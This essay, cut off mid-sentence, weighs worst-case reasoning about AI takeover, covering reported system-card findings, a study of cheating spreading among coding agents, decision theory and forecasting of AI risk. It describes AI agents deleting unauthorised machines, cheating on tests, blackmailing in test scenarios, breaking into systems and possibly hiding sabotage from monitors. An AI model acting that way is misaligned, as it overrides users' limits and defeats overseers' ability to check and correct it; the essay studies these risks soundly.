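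An AI can also behave badly without an attacker. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. S.K. attributes this to an xAI employee's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Barnett and colleagues regard such failures as rare and recognisably human. They compare suspecting friendly AIs of hidden motives to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison everyone. But we trust the coworker because we have long experience of people who bring cookies, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could take over. Commenters on Barnett and colleagues' essay add that human-like motives wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, since a selfish person with that much power would be dangerous too.

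The essay also criticizes the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly. Barnett and his colleagues think learning in childhood is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. S.K. replies that this kind of upbringing has been less successful at preventing extramarital sex. Upbringing may predict what people say they value better than it predicts what they do when tempted, and what matters with a powerful AI is what it does when tempted.

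### Intermediate power and iteration

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to resist correction, and that the ideas must then work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that AIs will go from weak to that strong so abruptly. They expect AIs to pass through a long range of intermediate power, in which people can see problems and fix them. Microsoft, for example, has intermediate power, since it is much harder to shut down than a simple tool but couldn't easily take over the world. Engineers made cars and planes safer by fixing problems as they saw them, and Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, they stress that they still think safety research is needed, and expect it to work.

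Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this argument with a story about people who raise dragons as slaves. They argue that it doesn't matter how slowly the dragons grow if the dragons wait until they are adults to kill everyone. Barnett and his colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

S.K. argues that an AI that wanted to take over might wait, because no existing model could survive without people or defeat them. Such an AI would gain nothing by trying now, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance. S.K. also points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company improves its AIs step by step and still ends up with a hostile one. An earlier version had already become misaligned, but nobody noticed because people couldn't read its reasoning. The story illustrates that iteration depends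 on faults showing up while people can still correct them, though it isn't evidence that events will unfold this way.

Suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which 95 show up in ordinary use and five appear only when the AI could get away with acting on them. If each new version fixes 30 per cent of the remaining visible faults, about three of the 95 will be left after ten versions, along with all five of the others. The developers would see rapid improvement whether or not those five existed.

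An AI could also be dangerous without hiding its motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that even an honest AI's motives have to lead to safe behaviour in new conditions "on the first safety-critical try".

If Barnett and his colleagues are right, AIs with intermediate power should reveal their faults in ways developers can fix, whereas S.K.'s view implies that ordinary faults should become rarer while the dangerous ones stay hidden. Developers would see much the same thing either way, so their reasons for thinking that AIs misbehave matter more than how often it happens.

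### Shortcuts and real attacks

An AI that breaks a rule could be deliberately opposing its developers to pursue an aim they reject. It could also be taking a careless shortcut to finish a job it was given, or responding to an artificial setting that researchers built to tempt it or that it doesn't believe is real. Only deliberate opposition makes the AI the kind of adversary that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

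Developers mostly report models taking shortcuts. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes an example from a simulation of work inside the company. A user had authorised the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose numbers 5 to 7 instead, without checking with the user, and killed processes that were still running. It later admitted that some unsaved work might be lost. Although its actions were destructive, the model stopped when the user objected, which a saboteur would not have done so readily.

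Some shortcuts have become much rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions 25 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2 per cent and Mythos Preview 0.8 per cent. Early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaved more seriously, but Anthropic was "fairly confident" that they were trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals.

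Progress in reducing cheating was slower. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20 per cent when researchers told it not to. Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 and 37.5 per cent, respectively.

"Careless" may also be the wrong word for some of this behaviour. The June 2026 system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and its sister model Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal workings and concluded that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Knowingly putting a task above a rule is more deliberate than an innocent mistake, though it is not an attempt to defeat the user.

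An AI system's motive may not matter much to those it harms. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face apparently weren't hostile to it, but they still broke into its systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some training for two weeks afterwards, and that its safeguards must now account for a misaligned model causing harm without a malicious user. A security engineer can therefore have good reason to include the AI in a threat model even if nobody has shown that it is hostile.

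Evidence of deliberate opposition outside tests is much weaker. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, deception and hiding uncertainty, each in less than 1 per cent of traffic. The monitor found no scheming, sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) in real use, although all three had appeared in synthetic tests.

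Ten million runs with no detected sabotage would suggest a rate below about three in ten million, but only if the monitor would have recognised every case. An AI that could hide sabotage from the monitor would produce the same record. A rate below 1 per cent can still mean many incidents, since 0.5 per cent of ten million runs is 50,000.

### Behaviour in artificial settings

The most alarming examples come from tests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, and several models that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed. These results show that the models could behave this way, which is what a designer looking for flaws needs to know. But the researchers chose the situations, so the results can't tell us how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

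To estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, OpenAI's researchers simulated that use before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the simulation's estimates with what happened after four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, one of the four, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcome. The simulation predicted rates of misbehaviour better than methods based on conversations chosen for being adversarial. This is direct evidence that worst cases are a poor basis for estimates about AI too, at least for misbehaviour common enough to measure. We can't infer much from it about something an AI would do only once, when it had the power to succeed.

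Models can often detect when they are being tested, and this can make them look better or worse behaved than they are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

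A model might also misbehave more in a test because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, often considers whether its surroundings are simulated. Transformer reported that the institute also said models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in the real world. A model that will do harm when it believes it is in a test is therefore dangerous outside tests too, if it can make the same mistake.

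Outside readers of system cards raise further doubts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that many of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they were judging, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* says that a model faking good values could still pass many of OpenAI's published tests. This criticism of the tests is fair, but it would apply equally if the model that passed them were honest.

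OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions when browsing or doing office work. Barnett and his colleagues would predict this improvement. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. If monitoring continues to get harder, developers will be less able to find the faults that iteration is supposed to fix.

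The damage from each failure may also grow faster than failures become rare. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's rating of alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". He attributes the rise to capabilities improving faster than alignment techniques. If failures became ten times rarer but did 100 times as much damage on average, the expected harm would be ten times as great.

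### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid tested how much an agent's behaviour depends on what it sees other agents do. The 17 experiments, whose predictions were registered in advance, used about 20,000 agents from six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that passed it.

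When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, where agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44 per cent) cheated.

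When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats was only partly effective. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

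These agents seem to have been working out what the system would tolerate, as a new employee might, rather than trying to sabotage it. They often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for cheating, and a note admitting that the test was faulty roughly halved copying in two of the three models Vaid tried it on.

But the study also weakens the argument that rare failures are tolerable when nobody is attacking. If each of 16 agents had an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69 per cent. A single accepted cheat can lead most of the team to cheat. Imitation can therefore make rare harms common, as an attacker would by searching for them. Someone who tested the agents only one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat in teams.

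Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. About 80 per cent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and the total includes each agent once for every round it took part in. Results varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30 per cent on one problem when honest agents stayed silent, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. The study shows that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it does so in the systems companies run.

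### What would change each side's mind

The evidence so far supports designing for AIs that break rules, conceal things and sometimes break into other people's computers. It doesn't require designers to assume that an AI is omnipotent, since the agents in these cases had ordinary access and used it badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast gets less support. They are right that training can produce AIs that knowingly do what their developers forbid. But most of this behaviour served a task that someone had set, and it often changed when people changed the training data or a line of the instructions. To support the forecast more strongly, researchers would have to find an AI that pursues an aim of its own across many unrelated tasks in ordinary use, and hides that aim from people who try to remove it. Pope should find that evidence hard to dismiss, as should Barnett and his colleagues, especially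 if more capable models behaved this way more often.

Evidence that would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares is harder to collect, because a patient adversary would also behave well while it was weak. S.K. thinks that to reject their argument, someone would have to show either that a powerful AI is impossible, or that people can align one by testing weaker systems or by transferring alignment from them. Researchers could start by giving models hidden aims and asking colleagues who don't know the aims to find them by examining the models' internal workings. If the colleagues succeeded reliably, including with models trained to resist detection, developers would have a reason to trust an AI's good behaviour that didn't depend on its being weak. Repeated failure would count against relying on iteration, even if every published rate of misbehaviour kept falling.

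## What a worst-case analysis can say about probability

Decision theory helps distinguish preparing for the worst case from predicting it, because it separates the rule people use to choose an action from the probabilities they assign to outcomes.

### Two defences

Suppose a company can buy a cheap defence for 1 unit of money or a strong one for 10. If a strong attacker appears, the cheap defence fails and the company loses another 100. The strong defence always holds.

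| | Cost with no strong attacker | Cost with a strong attacker | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap defence | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| Strong defence | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax is a decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Here the worst outcomes are 101 and 10, and the rule picks the strong defence whether the chance of a strong attacker is 90 per cent or one in a billion.

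A company that wants the lowest expected cost does need to know that chance, p. The cheap defence costs 1 + 100p on average, which is more than 10 only if p is above 9 per cent.

Someone who sees the company buy the strong defence therefore learns little about what the company expects. It may have used minimax and have no view about attackers. If it instead minimised its expected cost, the purchase shows only that its p is above 9 per cent, which could mean 10 or 95.

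When the stakes are higher, we can infer even less from the purchase about the buyer's estimate of p. If a successful attack would cost 100,000, the strong defence is the better buy whenever p is above 0.009 per cent, so people who strongly disagree about the danger could all buy it. This is how Christiano could reject a training method because of one plausible failure story and still expect things to go well.

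The minimax choice also depends on which attackers the company puts in the table. If it adds one who can defeat both defences, the worst cost becomes 101 for the cheap defence and 110 for the strong one, so the minimax choice is the cheap one. Mickens jokes about the same situation, with the Mossad as the attacker.

### Wald's least favourable distribution

The statistician Abraham Wald made minimax part of a general theory of decisions. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) describes a decision as a game between an experimenter and Nature. The experimenter chooses what to do without knowing the true state of the world, which Nature has chosen. Wald granted that we can hardly say Nature wants to do harm, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who doesn't know Nature's choice to behave as if Nature wanted to.

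In this game Nature can choose at random, with any probabilities. An experimenter who knew those probabilities could choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Wald calls the probabilities that make this lowest loss largest the least favourable distribution. He proved that under fairly general conditions the minimax choice is also the best choice for someone who believes the least favourable distribution. A person who uses minimax therefore acts like someone with that pessimistic belief, whether or not they hold it.

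In the company's case, Nature chooses p. A company that knew p would pay the lesser of 1 + 100p and 10. That amount rises until p reaches 9 per cent and then stays at 10, so every value of p from 9 to 100 per cent is least favourable.

A version of the game that uses regret gives a single figure. Regret is the difference between what you paid and what you would have paid if you had known what was coming. The cheap defence leads to a regret of 0 without an attacker and 91 with one. For the strong defence, the figures are 9 and 0. As *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains, the theory works in the same way for regret as for loss. A company that knew p would expect a regret of 91p from the cheap defence or 9(1 − p) from the strong one, and would choose the smaller. Nature makes the smaller one as large as possible by making them equal:

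91p = 9(1 − p), so p = 0.09

The least favourable distribution now gives the attacker a probability of 9 per cent. We calculated this figure from three losses, without any information about attackers, so it isn't a forecast. If a successful attack caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the same calculation would give 0.9 per cent, which isn't a forecast either, because attackers would be just as common as before.

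According to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, a 2014 paper on decisions with imperfect models, a person who follows minimax "treats all situations with extreme pessimism". The statistician I. J. Good, who later wrote about superintelligent machines, had proposed a test in 1952 that deals with part of this criticism. He thought minimax was reasonable if and only if the least favourable distribution is "reasonable according to your body of beliefs". The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent quote this test at the head of their 2020 paper, *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*.

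To pass Good's test in the original example, the company must find it believable that a strong attacker has at least a 9 per cent chance of appearing. If everything it knows points to one in 10,000, the cheap defence has an expected cost of 1.01, and paying 10 is hard to justify. The company only has to judge whether p could be 9 per cent or more, which is easier than estimating p. But it still has to look at evidence about attackers, so it is too strong to say that a strong-adversary assumption has nothing to do with likelihood.

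### Forecasts distorted on purpose

*“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) uses robust control, a method borrowed from engineering, to study planning with a model the planner doesn't fully trust. The planner imagines that a "perverse nature" will pick the worst model from a set of models close to the planner's own. The planner can find a good plan by forecasting with a deliberately distorted model, then choosing the best action as if that forecast were true. The planner uses the distorted model, without believing it, to get a plan that works tolerably well if the original model is somewhat wrong.

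A formula that Hansen and Sargent derive in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows how large the distortion can be. For each possibility,

worst-case weight is proportional to ordinary probability × exp(−U/ξ)

where U measures how well the plan does if that possibility is true, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number that measures how far the planner trusts the ordinary probabilities. A planner with a very large ξ hardly changes them. One with a small ξ moves a lot of weight onto the possibilities where the plan does badly.

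Suppose the company believes there is a 1 per cent chance of a strong attacker, and takes U to be minus its costs. When it evaluates the cheap defence, the formula gives the attacker a weight of 2.7 per cent with ξ at 100 and 60 per cent with ξ at 20. When it evaluates the strong defence, the weight stays at 1 per cent for any value of ξ, because the company pays 10 either way. A cautious company could therefore give the same attacker a weight of 60 per cent when evaluating one defence and 1 per cent when evaluating the other, although its forecast is 1 per cent in both cases.

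A cautious planner who thinks a threat has a 1 per cent probability can make the same choices as an ordinary planner who puts it at 60 per cent. Hansen and Sargent accept this, and say the cautious planner's choices would be optimal if the distorted model were true. In the journal version of *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), they suggest studying how the worst-case distribution changes with the planner's caution, "in the spirit of Good", to learn which kinds of uncertainty matter most.

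A worst-case analysis can also include models that nobody believes in, added for technical reasons. Planners want plans they will still want to follow next year, and one way to ensure this is to enlarge the set of models that the imaginary opponent can choose from. Hansen and Sargent warn that the worst case may then come from models that the planner added for this reason and considers implausible, in which case it fails Good's test.

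### Worst cases in a chain of probabilities

Forecasters often break an AI catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 0.5 chance that people build a superintelligence, a 0.3 chance that it is misaligned if they do, and a 0.2 chance that it succeeds in taking over if it is misaligned. The chance of a takeover is then

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

or 3 per cent.

An engineer designing a secure data centre might sensibly assume that any misaligned superintelligence will defeat every barrier that has a flaw. If the engineer also uses this assumption in the forecast, the last factor becomes 1 and the product rises to 15 per cent. If the engineer then assumes that the AI is misaligned as well, the product rises to 50 per cent. That is almost 17 times the original figure, although nothing has made a takeover more likely.

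The figures of 15 and 50 per cent are upper bounds. Someone who accepts the 0.5 and the 0.3 can't consistently put the risk above 15 per cent, but could put it anywhere below that. An upper bound is informative when it is low, and 50 per cent is too high to tell us much. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance of a superintelligence by 2030, for example, the risk of one taking over by then would be no higher than that, and we could know this without settling what its goals would be.

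Yudkowsky and Soares also put the last factor close to 1, but they argue for that value as a forecast, while the engineer only has a reason to design as if it were that high.

Smaller adjustments are harder to notice. A careful person might raise each factor by 0.1 to be safe, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 7.2 per cent. That is more than double the original estimate, though none of the three changes looks unreasonable.

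### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divided the question into six steps. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress, some of which start from the computing power of the brain |
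| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Systems that can plan would be useful for a great many jobs |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | Developers find it hard to specify an AI's aims and to check them, but they may learn how |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Competition and deception could lead people to use systems they shouldn't |
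| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | People would notice and fight back, but might fail |
| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | It would probably destroy most of the value of the future |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to around 10 per cent.

Carlsmith argues at length for each step, but his arguments don't determine the probabilities he assigns. A reader could accept everything he says about people fighting back and still prefer 20 or 70 per cent to his 40. He presents the figures as his own subjective judgements, and they are mainly useful for showing readers where they disagree with him.

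An assumption about AI's power can also change a forecast substantially. If we assume that power-seeking AI always wins, the fifth factor becomes 1 and the product rises from 5 to 13 per cent. If we also assume the worst case for the third and fourth factors, the product rises to 49 per cent.

Soares's forecast, by contrast, applies if someone builds a superintelligence. To get a comparable figure from Carlsmith's chain, we can leave out the first two steps, which gives about 10 per cent. Assuming that the AI always wins raises this to about 25 per cent, still far below the 90 per cent or more that MIRI's leaders expect. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether developers can build safe systems and whether they would use unsafe ones.

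Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2 per cent. He later admitted that the estimate was far too low. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is good at surviving them, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. With an 80 per cent chance at every stage, Trump's overall chance would have been 26 per cent.

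A single product also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether each of three factors is 10 or 90 per cent, thinks both equally likely, and treats the factors as independent. The average of the eight possible products is 12.5 per cent, but four of them are below 1 per cent and one is 73 per cent. The average is the right figure for deciding today whether to buy a defence, while the spread shows how much the forecaster could gain by finding out which factors are high.

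### Whether anyone can estimate the factors

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these numbers mean much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability estimate, and that none works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to generalise from past cases. A car insurer looks at the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimates might vary by 20 per cent or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar. Forecasters who want past cases for AI have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

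Even plenty of data may not be enough to estimate the probability of an extreme event. Titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths followed a clear mathematical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a chance of about three in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the data stop far short of extinction and a very slight curve in the trend line would make the answer 1,000 times smaller.

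Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar that night at exactly two-thirds, which he can do because he knows the burglar is searching a fixed number of plaster busts for a jewel. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids. They work out how often large impacts should happen from records of thousands of small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address losing control of an AI.

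That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to governments using them to justify restricting what people can do, but not to people making them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the last steps of a chain like Carlsmith's, where nobody has observed anything similar, and weaker against the early steps, where progress in AI provides plenty of evidence. They favour forecasts of milestones and economic effects, provided the question is clear. They agreed with a forecast on the site Metaculus that gave a 96 per cent chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in exams, and they think we learn little about the world from that.

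A commenter on the essay thought that this uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it.

An unreliable number can also be worth writing down, because other people can check it against the author's other beliefs. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. They also say that a crippling AI cyberattack has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that if it happened they would raise their estimate to one in 1,000. These answers contradict each other, because the cyberattack route alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their total. If they had called the risk "negligible", nobody could have found the mistake. But checking for contradictions can't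 show which of several consistent forecasts is right.

Another commenter pointed out that it isn't clear what people giving a P(doom) assume about efforts to prevent disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it. Someone certain they would succeed might put the chance of extinction near zero, even though deflecting the asteroid would still be necessary. For asteroids, we can estimate the danger without a response and then consider the response separately. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so the commenter doubted that anyone could define a future without such efforts. A designer avoids this difficulty by asking what would happen if a particular safeguard were missing. The answer can justify the safeguard even if the designer's overall P(doom) is low because they expect someone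 to install it.

### Why track records don't settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They are replying to the idea that past success might justify trusting a forecaster who can't explain a number. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1 per cent for anything less likely than that, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

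To compare them, suppose we use the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the small fraction ε of events that are rarer than this, and on those F's average score is better by only about ε. Over all events, F's advantage is therefore about ε², or one in 10,000. Individual scores vary by much more than that because of luck, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts, luck still moves the average by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out,

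√(0.1/N) must be much smaller than ε²

so N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses the squared error, F's overall advantage is about ε³ and N is of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect G's habit in practice.

This shows that an average score is a poor way to find the problem. It would be better to look only at the events to which G gave 1 per cent. Their true probabilities average 0.5 per cent, so among 2,000 of them about 10 would happen, when 20 should if G's forecasts were right. That difference is usually enough to reveal the problem, and finding it would take about 200,000 forecasts in all, rather than 100 million. If the risks were really one in a million, a few hundred forecasts of 1 per cent would be enough, since the chance that none of 300 independent 1 per cent events happens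 is about 5 per cent.

We could catch a forecaster who exaggerated rare risks such as bank failures or dam collapses by checking the forecasts against hundreds of past cases. We can't do this for human extinction, because nobody has that many comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor began with this problem, and a better scoring rule wouldn't solve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it, and then spend their time with others who fear it. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will report the high end.

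The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, though it doesn't establish how large the bias is. The point about scoring is less convincing. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.01 per cent does best under the logarithmic score by reporting the average, about 1 per cent. That is far above the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the correct probability given those beliefs.

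### What forecasters have said

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other about risks to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the most careful exercise of its kind. The table shows the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

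| | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave one at least 100 times smaller. The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

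Without evidence that persuades either group, it is hard to say which to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards the superforecasters, because training in forecasting has helped people predict political events better than subject experts do. But they add that even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high. Titotal shows an even wider spread in a survey that asked AI experts about extinction within five years, with answers ranging from one in ten to one in 100 billion.

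How a question is asked may affect survey results as much as who answers it. In 2023 the same institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, the median answers were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1-in-X". The medians fell to one in 15 million for extinction and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier AI figure.

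Titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. In an older experiment, people guessed that the United Nations had more African members after a roulette wheel stopped at a high number. The institute changed the form of the question and the examples at the same time, so its results don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show that the lower figure is right, since the lightning example may have pulled answers down just as a percentage scale pulls them up. They do suggest that most members of the public have no settled estimate.

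Modesty can also lead people to overestimate a risk. Titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows little about volcanoes. Someone asks him for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that it won't, so he says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. His mistake is close to the one Schneier complained about in worst-case thinking, since the less Ed knows about a disaster, the more likely he thinks it is. Ignorance is a good reason for Ed to give a wide range, but it doesn't justify starting that range at 5 per cent.

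Officials also differ over what counts as a high P(doom). According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would have called her an optimist only if her figure had been about 1,000 times lower.

### Whether imagining a disaster makes it seem likelier

People who design for the worst case spend a lot of time imagining disasters, and this might affect their forecasts even if they know that a design assumption isn't a prediction. In *Imagining Threats*, Schneier (2009) discusses the US Department of Homeland Security's decision to invite science fiction writers to think of ways terrorists could attack the country. He expected such exercises to make people overestimate the danger. We tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and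 a professional writer's idea for an attack comes to mind very easily. People who hear many such ideas may also feel that they have less control, which makes risks seem larger.

Schneier had no experiment on imagined terrorism to support this, and the experiments he describes suggest the opposite. Magne Jørgensen ran four experiments with software engineers and found that analysing a project's risks in more depth could make them more optimistic about the project.

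The order in which people think of risks may explain this. Jørgensen suggested that engineers start with the most serious problems and work down to ones they can easily manage, so the mild risks are freshest in their minds. Schneier compares this to another experiment, in which people held their hands in cold water for a minute, then did it again with an extra 30 seconds during which the water slowly warmed. Most preferred the longer session because it ended less badly, even though it involved more discomfort in total.

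Schneier thinks the opposite happens when people list terrorist threats. They begin with the obvious attacks and, when pressed for more, move on to stranger and more frightening ones. If he and Jørgensen are both right, imagining risks can raise or lower people's estimates depending on where they stop. A researcher looking for ways an AI might defeat a safeguard might overestimate the danger if they stop on finding a frightening one, or become too confident, like Jørgensen's engineers, if they go on to work out how to repair each flaw.

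Neither result measures what years of imagining AI takeovers do to a person's P(doom). To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to write detailed failure stories, equally detailed stories in which the safeguards hold, or nothing, and then ask everyone for their P(doom). If the first group gave much higher figures without learning any new facts, forecasters would have reason to discount estimates from people whose job is to imagine failures.

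## What happened to worst-case assumptions in other fields

In several other fields, planners wrote down worst cases long enough ago that we can now compare them with events. Critics of AI forecasts fear that people will come to believe a worst case because they plan for it, as has happened in climate science, public health and defence. Cryptographers have more often made the opposite mistake of dismissing an attacker as theoretical until one appeared.

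### A theoretical attacker becomes practical

By the 1990s cryptographers were studying chosen-ciphertext attackers, who can make up encrypted texts, have them decrypted, and use the results to work out a different message. Few real attackers can have texts decrypted on request, so people often considered a weakness to this attack "only a theoretical weakness", as *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) noted. The paper then showed that an attacker needed only one bit of information from each decryption, and that ordinary web servers were revealing that bit.

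The attack works on RSA, a public-key system that turns a message m into c = mᵉ mod n, where e and n are public and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. An attacker who has intercepted c picks a number s and sends the server c × sᵉ mod n, which decrypts to m × s mod n. The server expects every decrypted message to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, and many servers returned an error if it didn't. When the attacker gets past that check, they know that

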